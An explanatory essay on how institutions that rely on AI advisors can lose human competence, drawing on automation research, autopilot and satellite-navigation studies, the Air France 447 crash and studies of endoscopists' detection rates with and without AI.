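# Designing AI Advisors So That Institutions Keep Their Human Competence

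## What does it mean for an institution to lose competence to an AI advisor?

An AI advisor is an AI system that gives people in an institution analysis, drafts or recommendations, while those people remain responsible for the decision. In an imaginary ministry unit, twelve analysts assess the foreign companies that supply equipment for the power grid. Three years ago, an analyst read a company's accounts, called people in the industry and wrote a four-page assessment for the minister. Now an AI system writes the assessment in a few minutes, and the analyst corrects a name or softens a claim before signing it. The unit produces more assessments than it used to, and the minister's office prefers them. The unit's remaining competence is what its analysts could still do if the system got a supplier badly wrong, or if the vendor withdrew it for a month.

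Whether an institution has lost competence depends on its capacity, meaning what it can reliably do through its staff, routines, records and training. It loses competence to an AI advisor when the people who sign its decisions can no longer check the advice, replace it or manage without it. Some of these losses may be harmless, as the loss of shorthand has been for most offices, so which skills are worth keeping is a separate question.

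Arrangements like the ministry's are ordinary in late 2026. More than a billion people use conversational AI every week, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). In the United States, Gallup's running survey of employees, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found in August that 32% used AI at work at least a few times a week and 16% used it daily. Over 70% of public servants in a ten-country survey sponsored by Google also use AI, according to *Over 70% of Public Servants Worldwide Use AI* (2026), a release from the Washington think tank ITIF.

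AI systems are good enough to tempt institutions to rely on them. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion piece of July 2026, reports that human experts answer about 65% of the doctoral-level science questions in GPQA correctly, while the leading model answers about 94%. The systems do worse at tasks that require reasoning over professional documents. In September 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra met every grading criterion on 31% of its attempts at such tasks. The standard is strict, since missing a single criterion fails the attempt, but a minister might well hold a signed assessment to a similar one, so someone still has to check the drafts.

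### Skill with the tool and skill without it

When an analyst lets the system read the accounts for her, she hands part of a mental task to a tool, which is called cognitive offloading. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that offloading can free mental resources and improve efficiency, but that research also points to possible long-term effects on how people develop and keep skills. Offloading need not do harm. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites two meta-analyses, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved students' operational and problem-solving skills. The paper suggests that generative AI might have a different effect because a calculator takes over the arithmetic and leaves the person to compose the thought, whereas a system that drafts an assessment takes over the composing as well. It calls this a hypothesis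 with early and limited support, which seems right.

Automation bias is a separate problem, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, a medical paper from September 2026, divides it into omission and commission. In the ministry, an analyst commits an error of omission if she overlooks a sanctions risk because the draft does not mention it. She commits an error of commission if she drops a correct view of a supplier because the draft contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report* describes a randomized experiment with 2,784 participants, in which people corrected fewer of the AI's wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, and also when they thought well of AI.

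An uncaught error does not prove that an analyst has lost any skill, because even a skilled analyst can approve a bad draft without checking it carefully when she is busy. But approving drafts this way week after week is also how she would lose that skill.

Two words describe the loss itself. Deskilling is the loss, through disuse, of a skill that a person or organization once had. Never-skilling is the failure of newcomers to acquire a skill because a machine did the work that would have taught it. Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Teammate*, relay a case from hospital training that looks like never-skilling: a second-year resident hands in an AI-generated note, flawless in structure and detail, and struggles to explain the reasoning behind it. (They add a third possibility, mis-skilling, in which the learner picks up a faulty skill that passes for a real one.)

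Nobody could have spotted that resident's difficulty from the note, and nobody can spot an institution's loss of skill from work done with the AI. The main measure of retained skill is therefore unaided performance, meaning how well people do a task without the AI. The invented figures below illustrate why other measures can't replace it. Each is the number of assessments, out of 100, that an independent reviewer would accept.

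| Unit | With the AI, today | Without the AI, before it arrived | Without the AI, today |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 70 | 75 |
| B | 90 | 70 | 70 |
| C | 90 | 70 | 45 |
| D (all staff hired since) | 90 | no figure | 30 |

In all four units, the AI's drafts are sound 90 times in 100 and the staff pass them on largely unchanged, so the score of 90 in the first column measures the tool. The staff's own ability has improved in Unit A, stayed the same in Unit B and fallen by more than a third in Unit C. Unit D's staff never had an earlier level of skill to fall from, so a before-and-after comparison would not reveal their weakness. It shows only when they are compared with people who learned the work without the tool.

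It might seem that the problem disappears once staff check the drafts properly. It shrinks, but a good AI hides the difference between strong and weak checkers too. Let $e$ be the share of drafts with a serious error and $c$ the share of those errors that the staff catch and repair. If they never spoil a good draft, the share of sound assessments is

$$1 - e(1 - c).$$

Suppose 10% of an AI advisor's drafts contain an error. If staff catch 60% of those errors, 96% of the final drafts are correct, and if they catch only 10%, 91% are. If the AI improves until only 2% of its drafts contain an error, those figures rise to 99.2% and 98.2%. The two staffs differ in skill as much as before, but the gap that a manager can see has shrunk from five percentage points to one.

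*Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) proposes a set of measures based on the possibility that a system improves what a person and machine achieve together while weakening what the person can do alone. Asking staff how they feel about their work cannot replace testing what they can do alone. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes a study by Ong and colleagues in which clinicians worked through difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI. With the AI, they felt more confident and found the work easier, even when they had switched from a right answer to a wrong one. In about a third of cases, the rise in confidence was unjustified.

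The ministry needs a fallback, which is the human ability to do the work when the AI breaks down, becomes unavailable or meets a case it cannot handle. Unit C still has a fallback, though a poor one, and Unit D has almost none.

### The ironies of automation

The worry that automation undermines its own human backup is much older than AI advisors. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge set it out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which dealt mainly with process-plant control rooms and included some examples from the flight deck.

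Her argument starts with a designer who considers the human operator unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator keeps the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, and must also monitor the machine. In the ministry, the AI writes up the ordinary suppliers, which have audited accounts and a long record, while the analysts get the unusual one, which has hidden owners and no published figures.

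But operators used the ordinary cases to practise for the strange ones. An experienced operator changes the state of a plant with very few adjustments, and the output moves smoothly to its new level, whereas under an inexperienced operator it swings back and forth around the target. This physical skill decays without use, so a veteran who has spent years watching an automated plant may be a beginner again. Bainbridge thought that knowledge also depends on use. People retrieve what they use often, and they build a working understanding of a process only by acting on it and seeing what happens. They would not retain classroom teaching without practical exercises.

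The operator then has to take over when the automatic system can no longer control the plant. Something is probably wrong, so the operator needs more skill than usual but has had less practice. The operator also lacks a feel for the current state of the plant. Bainbridge mentions that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get that feel. An analyst who has not followed a supplier for two years would have much the same problem on the morning the minister calls. The irony is that automation can make the difficult parts of a job harder by taking away the easy parts.

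Bainbridge doubted that people could stay sharp just by watching the machine closely. Even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Keeping a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A sign-off sheet for AI drafts may well fail in the same way. More fundamentally, if the institution installed the computer because it decides better than a person, the person has no good standard for overruling it. She can judge little more than whether a decision looks generally acceptable.

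Most of this concerns machines that act, but Bainbridge also considered machines that advise. She expected a person who follows advice to react more slowly, and in a less integrated way, than one who works out the steps himself, and to get no practice in thinking. Her argument therefore still applies when a human formally makes the decisions. She called it perhaps the final irony that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, because their operators so rarely have anything to do.

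The World Economic Forum piece applies the argument about control rooms to office work without qualification, using the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts and may lose the feel for what a contract leaves out. There are at least two reasons to be more cautious. First, an operator may have only seconds or minutes to respond, while an analyst often has days, and Bainbridge herself wrote that people can be impressive problem solvers when nobody is rushing them. Second, editing is closer to the real work than watching a dial is, since the analyst at least reads every page, and she may keep up some of her skill by doing it. But having a few days to respond does not give an analyst the kind of knowledge that grows only through years of use.

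Bainbridge reasoned step by step, citing a handful of studies for individual steps and qualifying the important claims with "may". Strauch, in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (2017), counted some 1,800 scholarly works that had cited Bainbridge's paper and judged that the problems it raised remained open. He also cites an experiment by Wickens and Kessel in which people who controlled a system by hand detected its failures better than people who monitored an automated one. Margondai and colleagues consider generative AI's effect on unaided skill an open question. An institution can use Bainbridge's argument to decide where to look for damage, but not to predict how much there will be.

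### Three kinds of loss

The loss described so far is an individual's, as when an analyst can no longer write a sound assessment alone. An institution can also lose its supply of new experts and the knowledge that its members hold in common. These losses often occur together, but any of them can occur without the others.

An institution's supply of experts depends on its training pipeline, the sequence of junior work that produces them. If the ministry's senior analysts keep practicing while the AI takes over the simple assessments that recruits used to write, no one loses any skill, but when the seniors retire in ten years, their replacements will only ever have edited. Bainbridge saw the beginnings of this in 1983, when former manual operators were monitoring the new automatic plants, which were, in her words, "riding on their skills". *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) makes the same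 point about junior staff in product development, and adds that the gap stays invisible until a truly new problem requires judgment that no one in the organization has had to build.

An institution can also lose competence because it stops bringing in new people to train. The *International AI Safety Report* cites US data showing that, since the release of ChatGPT, employment in AI-exposed jobs has fallen for younger workers but held steady or risen for older ones. A UK study found that firms with high exposure to AI had slowed their hiring, particularly for junior posts. Studies of Denmark and the United States found no effect on overall employment, so the change, if AI is the cause, is concentrated among junior workers. Hiring figures are only an indirect sign of lost competence, since a ministry that recruits as many juniors as before may still teach them only editing.

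An institution keeps its shared knowledge in its routines and records. In the supplier unit, this would include the habit of calling a certain port official before trusting a delivery date, a checklist written after an embarrassing mistake, and the file that explains why the unit changed its mind about a manufacturer in 2019. When the AI drafts the assessments, the files fill up with finished text and don't record what an analyst considered and rejected, unless somebody makes a point of including it. Analysts stop making the phone calls because no one needs them. *Innovating with Generative AI* describes a further step, in which an organization also uses AI to screen its ideas and simulate its customers' reactions. More of the feedback that would show the organization it was wrong then comes from AI too.

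Switching the system off may not restore the competence an institution has lost. *AI Debris* (2026), a paper on what failed AI systems leave behind, calls the reason "capability debris". Once the system has gone, organizations may be short of skilled staff and of tacit knowledge, the know-how that people have but never wrote down, though they often assume that their old abilities will come back. They may also trust their own people's judgment less than before. An analyst who is only out of practice could perhaps recover with some weeks of work on old cases. Replacing a missing generation of analysts would take about as long as training one, and if the last person who knew about the port official has retired, the unit will have to find out for itself which delivery dates to distrust.

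## What did autopilots and satellite navigation do to human skill?

Pilots and drivers handed part of their work to machines long before office workers did, so researchers have had time to test what these people can still do alone. Airline pilots are well suited to such tests because they all learned to fly by hand, and a simulator lets an experimenter turn off the automation without risk to anyone. Drivers who use satellite navigation are harder to study, but their situation is closer to that of the ministry's analysts because the device only recommends a route and the driver still steers.

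### Flying a 747 without its automation

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues put 16 working airline pilots into a Boeing 747-400 simulator and removed the automation in steps. The pilots averaged 17,844 flight hours, almost three-quarters of them in aircraft with a flight management computer, which follows a stored route from one waypoint to the next.

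The first tests covered hand-eye skills, meaning reading the instruments and handling the controls. The pilots flew with the autopilot on, then by hand with a flight director (a display that shows which way to steer), then by hand with only the basic instruments. An error meant straying more than 10 knots from an assigned speed or 300 feet from an assigned altitude, or far enough off course to push the course indicator to the end of its scale. Each pilot had three assignments of each type during the arrival, so the whole group had 48 of each type.

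| Errors during the arrival | Autopilot | By hand, with flight director | By hand, basic instruments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Speed | 8% | 23% | 15% |
| Altitude | 2% | 10% | 10% |

The pilots did a little worse by hand, but the differences were not statistically significant. They made few errors on the approach to the runway, but more when they had to abandon a landing and climb away. In those busy few minutes, they missed 38% of their speed assignments in one of the two hand-flown conditions and 6% in the other, though the paper's text and table differ on which was which. Only two of the 16 said they ever practised with all the aids off, so their hand-eye skills had lasted despite very little use.

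The pilots then had to navigate by radio beacons, without the flight management computer. All of them had trained on beacons, but none still practised with them. Fifteen of the 16 tuned the radio correctly and 15 reached the beacon, so they had not forgotten how to work the equipment, but they had trouble keeping track of the flight. Seven misjudged the point at which a pilot who cannot see the runway must give up the landing, and six then flew the wrong heading. Four never set the final course printed on their chart, and three descended below the published minimum altitude. Four read a descent aloud from the chart and then failed to make it. One pilot made none of these errors.

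For the last tests, the researchers secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument faults and introduced three of them.

| Fault | Noticed a problem | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed it | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot's altimeter lags | 100% | 69% | 81% | 75% left their assigned altitude |
| Pilot's heading indicator is skewed | 94% | 63% | 56% | 38% left their assigned heading |
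| All airspeed readings are wrong | 100% | 94% | 94% | 94% triggered the stall warning |

Almost all the pilots noticed that something was wrong, but with the first two faults, about a third never checked the other cockpit instruments, which still worked. All five who skipped this check during the altimeter fault drifted off their altitude. Pilots who diagnosed a fault correctly did not always handle it well. Fifteen pilots identified the airspeed fault, yet half of the group set off the stall warning at least four times, and one pilot did so 13 times. Pilots whose airlines had given them practice with puzzling instrument readings did no better than the rest, perhaps because they had rehearsed only a few familiar faults.

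Casner and colleagues suspected that the pilots had stopped following along while the computer navigated. An experimenter asked them roughly every two minutes what they were thinking about. They were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time when the computer was navigating and 5% of the time when it wasn't. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56, where 1 is a perfect match) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). These correlations could mean that inattention weakens skill, or that some people are less attentive with or without a computer.

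A bigger gap in the evidence is that the researchers had no earlier scores for these pilots, so they inferred a loss from the fact that the pilots had once trained in the skills. They also compared skills that had received unequal practice, since 11 of the 16 pilots at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off, while nobody navigated by beacon. Perhaps navigation had decayed only because it went unused. An older experiment, which Casner and colleagues describe, makes that less likely. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them from flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots had kept most of their hand-eye skill but had lost a significant part of their cognitive skill, such as recalling procedures and picturing where the aircraft was, even though both kinds of skill had gone unused for the same time.

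### Recent practice and precision

Bainbridge expected an operator's physical skills to decay without use. A larger study supports her, although the 747 pilots seem at first to contradict her. *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) tested 126 randomly selected pilots from a European airline on an instrument approach flown by hand. The pilots who had flown less recently were less precise. Recent practice predicted precision better than total flying hours or years since flight school did.

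*Stirring the Pot* (Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar, 2018), a second paper on the same pilots, reports that short-haul first officers stayed closer to the ideal approach path than long-haul captains, who had more flying hours but fewer recent landings. The first officers averaged about 3,400 flying hours and 16 landings in the previous 30 days, while the captains averaged about 15,000 hours and 3.5 landings. All of them approached Munich in a simulator, without an autopilot or a flight director, in gusty wind, light rain and cloud down to 270 feet. They were instructed to stay as close as possible to the ideal path.

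Some caution is in order, because the two groups also flew different aircraft. Short-haul pilots used an Airbus A320 simulator and long-haul pilots an A340. Airbus designed the two to handle alike, and Haslbeck and colleagues assume that pilots can control both with similar precision, but they acknowledge that the aircraft type could account for part of the difference. The groups also flew in somewhat different styles. A pilot's overall error on the approach combines the average distance from the ideal path, $m$, with the amount of wandering around that average, $s$:

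$$\text{error} = \sqrt{m^2 + s^2}.$$

A pilot can correct constantly, which keeps $m$ small but makes $s$ larger, or can fly smoothly and tolerate a steady offset. Long-haul pilots chose the smooth style more often, so some of their imprecision may come from a habit of leaving small errors alone rather than an inability to fix them.

The two studies are compatible because they measured error differently. In the 747 simulator study, straying 200 feet from the assigned altitude did not count as an error, while the Airbus simulator study counted every deviation from the ideal path. A pilot could therefore lose considerable precision and still stay within the 747 study's limits, and Casner and colleagues described their pilots' hand-flying as rusty. Hand-eye skill does fade without practice, but people who once learned it thoroughly only become sloppy. The navigation lapses were more serious,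 because a pilot who has lost track of the procedure may be miles from where he thinks he is.

### Air France 447

On June 1, 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The BEA, France's air accident investigator, reconstructed the flight from recorders that search teams raised from the seabed almost two years later.

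Ice blocked the aircraft's airspeed probes as it cruised at 35,000 feet, while the captain was out of the cockpit on his rest break. The autopilot disconnected, and the copilot in the right-hand seat took the controls and raised the nose. His colleague said that they had lost the speeds and asked him several times to descend. The left speed display recovered after 29 seconds, but the aircraft had already climbed and slowed. It peaked at about 38,000 feet and stalled, which means its wings no longer produced enough lift. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds while the copilot kept pulling the nose up. The recordings end less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

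According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, the investigators concluded that neither copilot had trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed. The BEA records that both had done an unreliable-airspeed exercise in the simulator during the 2008–2009 training season, but the exercise evidently didn't prepare them for this situation. The investigators also found that cooperation between the pilots broke down and that neither mentioned the stall warning. Some causes lay outside the cockpit. AVweb reports that Airbus and Air France already knew the airspeed probes were deficient, and that the European regulator had examined the icing problem and decided not to make replacement mandatory.

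This crash can't be shown to be a case of deskilling, because no measurement exists of what these pilots could do earlier. Their recent practice was also fairly typical of the job. In the 30 days before the crash, the captain had landed three times, one copilot twice and the other once, while the long-haul pilots in the Airbus study averaged between two and four landings. Other crews with similar records landed safely. The finding about training suggests instead that the copilots had never acquired the skill they needed for the conditions they met. A single crash can't show how other crews would have coped, but the 747 experiment gives a hint, since it included a similar failure. Fifteen of those 16 pilots also followed false airspeed readings until the stall warning went off, but 14 of them then lowered the nose.

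Counting many accidents does not make it easy to isolate the effect of skill erosion on accident rates. Leonidov (2025), in *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills*, identified 73 cases between 2010 and 2024 in which airline crews lost control in flight. In 41 of them, the reports cited deficient manual flying, late recognition of the aircraft's state or wrong control inputs. But a well-practised pilot can also make a wrong input when startled, and the list leaves out every crew that recovered. Leonidov concedes the difficulty. An accident like Air France 447 can still show in detail how the people in charge went wrong, and it can establish that a planned fallback may be missing when the automation stops working.

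### Satellite navigation

A driver who follows spoken directions to a hospital may not learn the route well enough to find it again alone. It would be more serious if years of following directions made her worse at finding her way anywhere. People often cite evidence of the first problem as though it proved the second.

*GPS use and navigation ability* (Miola, Muffato and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 23 studies and pooled the results of 18. GPS use was associated with slightly poorer knowledge of the surroundings (a correlation of −0.18) and a poorer self-rated sense of direction (−0.25). It had no clear relation to wayfinding, or getting to a destination (0.07, with a margin of error from −0.28 to 0.41). The wayfinding result is less reassuring than it looks because most of those experiments tested people while they were using GPS, and so measured the person and the device together, as the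 ministry does when it counts acceptable assessments.

In one experiment in the review, by Münzer and colleagues, people who followed turn-by-turn directions made fewer wrong turns than people with a map or a compass, but afterwards they knew less about how the place was laid out. Of the six experiments that compared what people knew about an area after using GPS or another method, two found that the GPS users knew less, two found that they did better on at least one measure, and two found no difference. The alternative to GPS matters, since one of the favourable results came from comparing GPS users with people who had asked passers-by for directions. On balance, GPS probably reduces what people learn about the places they pass through, though not always and not by much.

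The most cited evidence for a loss of general ability is Dahmani and Bohbot's *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation* (2020). They estimated how many hours 50 regular drivers in Montreal had spent using GPS over their lives, then had them find objects without GPS in virtual mazes surrounded by landmarks. In one maze, the drivers learned which path in each pair held an object. The researchers then paired the paths differently, so that each choice appeared from a new angle. Drivers who had learned where the objects lay in relation to the landmarks could still find them, while those who had memorized directions such as "go left at the pyramids" went wrong. Heavier GPS users did somewhat worse on this test and drew poorer maps of the other maze, with correlations of about −0.2, each accounting for roughly 4% of the differences between people.

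About three years later, 13 of the drivers came back. Those who had used GPS more in the meantime had declined more on the second of the two test rounds (correlation −0.68) and in map drawing (−0.52). These correlations are large but very uncertain with only 13 people, and the plausible range for the −0.68 runs from −0.10 to −0.91. Seven of the 22 follow-up correlations were distinguishable from zero, and there was no sign of a relation with the first test round.

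A much larger study, *Video gaming, but not reliance on GPS, is associated with spatial navigation* (Yavuz, He and colleagues, 2024), found no overall association between GPS reliance and navigation performance. It tested 817 people in the United States with a mobile game in which players memorize a map and then steer a boat to a series of hidden checkpoints. Earlier research had shown that scores in the game predict how well people find their way in real cities. The study used nearly the same questionnaire about GPS reliance as the Montreal study, and its sample was large enough that a link as strong as the one among the 50 Montreal drivers would very probably have shown up. The tasks differed, so GPS could still affect the memory for landmarks that the mazes test without affecting map-based navigation, but a broad decline in navigating ability looks unlikely.

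### Do poor navigators simply use GPS more?

People who get lost easily have a good reason to use GPS, and that alone would produce a correlation between GPS use and poor navigation. Dahmani and Bohbot tried to rule this out. They reasoned that people who use GPS to compensate for a weakness should rate their own sense of direction as poor, but they found no relation between those ratings and lifetime GPS use. They concluded that GPS use had caused the decline.

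The check is weak because the ratings were a poor guide to ability. In one maze they were unrelated to performance, and in the other, people who rated themselves higher did worse on the test rounds. A driver could easily navigate badly, rely on GPS for that reason and still think her sense of direction was fine. The result is also unusual. In Miola and colleagues' pooled data, heavier GPS users rated their sense of direction as worse, and PsyPost's *Use of GPS might reduce environmental knowledge and sense of direction* quotes the reviewers' suggestion that people with weaker internal abilities are more prone to rely on external devices. *How is GPS used?* summarizes studies in which people who depend on GPS also report more anxiety about finding their way and less inclination to explore, though the anxiety could well come before the dependence.

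*GPS use negatively affects environmental learning through spatial transformation abilities* (2019) has the same problem, although its title makes a causal claim. Ruginski and colleagues found that long-term GPS users were worse at mentally rotating objects and at imagining a scene from another position. But they measured everything at one point in time, and people who find mental rotation hard may be the ones who prefer spoken directions.

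Following the same people over time is better, and the Montreal follow-up adjusted for each driver's initial performance. Assigning some people to use GPS for months and others to go without, then testing everyone unaided, would be better still. The closest study in the review is a three-month experiment by Fajnerová and colleagues. It found no effect on wayfinding or judging directions, but the reviewers rated its risk of bias as high, and three months is short compared with a decade of driving. The claim that GPS destroys people's ability to navigate is therefore unproven, and any effect on people who had already learned to find their way is probably small.

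People who grew up with GPS may never develop navigation skills, a separate worry from losing them that is called never-skilling. *Does GPS Use Impair Navigation Skills?* (He, Protzko and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 1,065 adults of all ages, with results consistent with never-skilling among younger adults. But a survey of self-rated sense of direction cannot separate the effect of GPS from the effect of being young.

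### Which skills fade first

Cognitive skills seem to be the most easily lost, in particular remembering a procedure, keeping track of a changing situation and working out why two instruments disagree. Hand-eye skills last longer in people who have practised them until they no longer need to think, although the skills become less precise. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a meta-analysis of 457 reports on skills with a physical component, estimates that people who stop practising lose half of their training gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months and in speed after about 13 months. Occasional practice may slow the loss, which could be one reason why the 747 pilots kept more of their skill than these estimates suggest.

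No comparable figure exists for the thinking part of an expert's job. Leonidov uses a figure of about 30% for the decline in pilots' cognitive skills over four months and attributes it to Casner and colleagues, but their paper contains no such result. They tested each pilot on a single day, so they could not have measured a decline over four months.

The pattern is bad news for offices, because an analyst's work depends very little on hand-eye skill and largely on the tasks the 747 pilots did badly: knowing where a case stands, deciding what needs to happen next and finding out which of two conflicting sources is wrong. If the parallel holds, she will still notice odd figures for some time after she has stopped opening the supplier's accounts to check them. The missing cross-check was the warning sign in the simulator too, and a manager who asked only whether staff could still spot a problem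 would miss it.

No one knows how fast skills would decline in an office. Editing drafts may slow the decline. But the pilots had all reached a tested standard before the automation took over, and most ministries have never set one for their analysts. The pilots' tasks also had right answers printed on a chart, while an analyst assessing a supplier with hidden owners has no such answer to check against, so she may get no sign that her judgment has slipped.

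The GPS studies suggest that people may lose knowledge of particular cases before they lose the general skill. An analyst who signs 40 AI-written assessments in a year may still know how to assess a company but know very little about those 40 companies. If the system fails, she will have to start by reading the files.

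## Do doctors who work with AI get worse without it?

Casner and colleagues could not say how much skill their pilots had lost, because nobody had tested them earlier. Clinics do have earlier measurements for endoscopists, the doctors who examine the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube, because they routinely count what these doctors find. Some endoscopists now work with an AI that analyzes the same video and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp, a growth on the bowel lining. The doctor still decides what to remove, so the AI is an advisor, but its advice comes faster than the ministry's, while the doctor is looking.

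### Four Polish clinics

Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer unless a doctor finds and removes them. The adenoma detection rate is the percentage of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma or cancer. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors miss about 26% of adenomas in a single colonoscopy, and cites a recommended minimum detection rate of 25%. Patients whose doctors have higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer after the examination, or to die of it. According to *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter to a medical journal, this is probably because the rate reflects how thoroughly a doctor inspects the bowel.

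In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) used this rate to study four Polish centers that introduced AI at the end of 2021. The centers were taking part in a trial in which the AI switched on and off automatically by date. The main comparison covered 1,443 diagnostic colonoscopies done without AI, some in the three months before the centers introduced it and the rest in the three months after. It excluded each center's first 100 colonoscopies after the change. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had almost 28 years of experience on average.

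Before they began using AI, the doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4%). After they began using it, they found one in 145 of the 648 colonoscopies they did without it (22.4%). The difference is 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), so chance alone is an unlikely explanation, but the true drop could be slight or very large. If the patients were comparable, the doctors now found an adenoma in only about four of every five people in whom they would once have found one.

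Rates fell at all four centers, most at the two that started highest, but four of the doctors improved. The rate for the five women among the doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could easily be chance. Budzyń and colleagues point out that a center with unusually good figures in one period will tend to have more ordinary ones in the next anyway. That could explain why some centers fell further than others, but it would explain the fall in the overall average only if the whole group had done unusually well by chance in the autumn.

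### What else changed that winter

The mix of patients changed. The share of men rose from 38% to 45%, which should have raised the detection rate, and the median age fell from 62 to 59, which should have lowered it. Adjusting for sex and for being over 60 made almost no difference to the result. But the clinics did not record the reason for the examination in more than a third of cases, so no analysis can fully adjust for it.

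Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, in the middle of the study. The four centers used the freed capacity to see more people from their waiting lists, and their diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that tired or hurried doctors could account for the lower detection rate. The total workload probably rose less than the number of diagnostic colonoscopies did, because the screening examinations had stopped. The waiting lists may be a bigger problem for the comparison, since people who could wait for a colonoscopy may have had fewer precancerous growths to find.

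Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the study has no figures for how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel as they withdrew the camera, and that a change in this time could affect the detection rate considerably.

The results on the AI days complicate the explanation that doctors lost skill. With the AI switched on, the doctors' rate was 25.3%, higher than the 22.4% they managed without it in the same months but lower than the 28.4% they had achieved before they had AI (though the latter difference was not statistically significant). Perhaps their own searching had weakened so much that the AI only made up part of the loss. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that a similar decline may have made AI look more effective in earlier trials, if the doctors in the comparison groups had already come to rely on it. But different patients or a heavier schedule would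 also have lowered the rates both with and without AI.

Margondai and colleagues relay another objection, that the study's secondary measures did not fall significantly, which would be odd if the doctors had lost skill. This objection is weaker than it looks, because the average number of adenomas per colonoscopy did fall, from 0.54 to 0.43, and narrowly missed significance. Advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed level, but they were so rare (about six per 100 colonoscopies) that the study could have failed to detect a fall of almost half. No one has shown whether patients were harmed.

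Osmani also doubted that doctors with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and wondered whether they had simply changed their habits. The letters that followed the paper offer two versions of this idea. van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) describe "skill reallocation", in which doctors practice a task less once a tool reliably does it and turn their attention to something else, such as exposing the hidden folds of the bowel. Levartovsky and Kopylov cite an eye-tracking experiment by Troya and colleagues in which doctors' eyes moved less across the image when the AI was on, and they infer that doctors start looking for the AI's markings instead of for polyps. A doctor with that habit would do badly without the markings, even if she could still recognize every adenoma someone pointed out to her.

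In their reply, Budzyń and two co-authors called the study hypothesis-generating and asked for trials to establish whether the effect is real. That description is fair, because the evidence for the drop is fairly strong, but the evidence that AI caused it comes from its timing, and a lot else was happening that winter.

### Norway and Japan

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) is the best later test. Yuichi Mori is also an author of the Polish study, so the disagreement between the two studies does not come from rival research groups. Thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics each worked without AI, then with it, then without it again, doing 5,013 colonoscopies in all. Six were experienced, having already done more than 1,000 colonoscopies, and seven had done between 100 and 1,000. Pedersen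 and colleagues counted the colonoscopies in which a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimeters or more, a measure that does not require a laboratory to confirm what the polyp was.

| Doctors | What they found | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues, 19 experienced | An adenoma or cancer | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, 6 experienced | A polyp of 5 mm or more | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
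| Pedersen and colleagues, 7 inexperienced | A polyp of 5 mm or more | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors found more while they had the AI. After both groups stopped using it, neither differed significantly from its own starting point. Among the experienced doctors, three declined and three improved.

This is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out a loss. The margin of error for the experienced doctors allows for a drop from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last period. The inexperienced group also had well over a year between the first and last periods to improve through ordinary practice, which could have hidden some damage from the AI. The measure ignores polyps under 5 millimeters, so it wouldn't show whether a doctor had stopped noticing the smallest ones. And the AI had not improved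 the experienced doctors' results, so perhaps they had never come to rely on it.

The studies also differed in timing. The Polish doctors alternated between days with AI and days without it, while the Norwegians stopped using AI altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may disappear once doctors stop using AI. If it does, an average over 100 or more colonoscopies could hide a decline in the Norwegians' first few weeks without AI.

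A Japanese study is harder to reconcile with the Polish one because its doctors also alternated between working with and without AI. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed doctors at a single center that put AI in half of its examination rooms. The study compared 2,356 patients examined with AI from 2021 to 2023 with 2,356 similar patients examined without it, and kept a running tally of results against an expected rate. Unaided detection did not decline over the three years. Doctors who started with a detection rate of at least 25% got better at working without the AI, and those who started lower stayed about the same.

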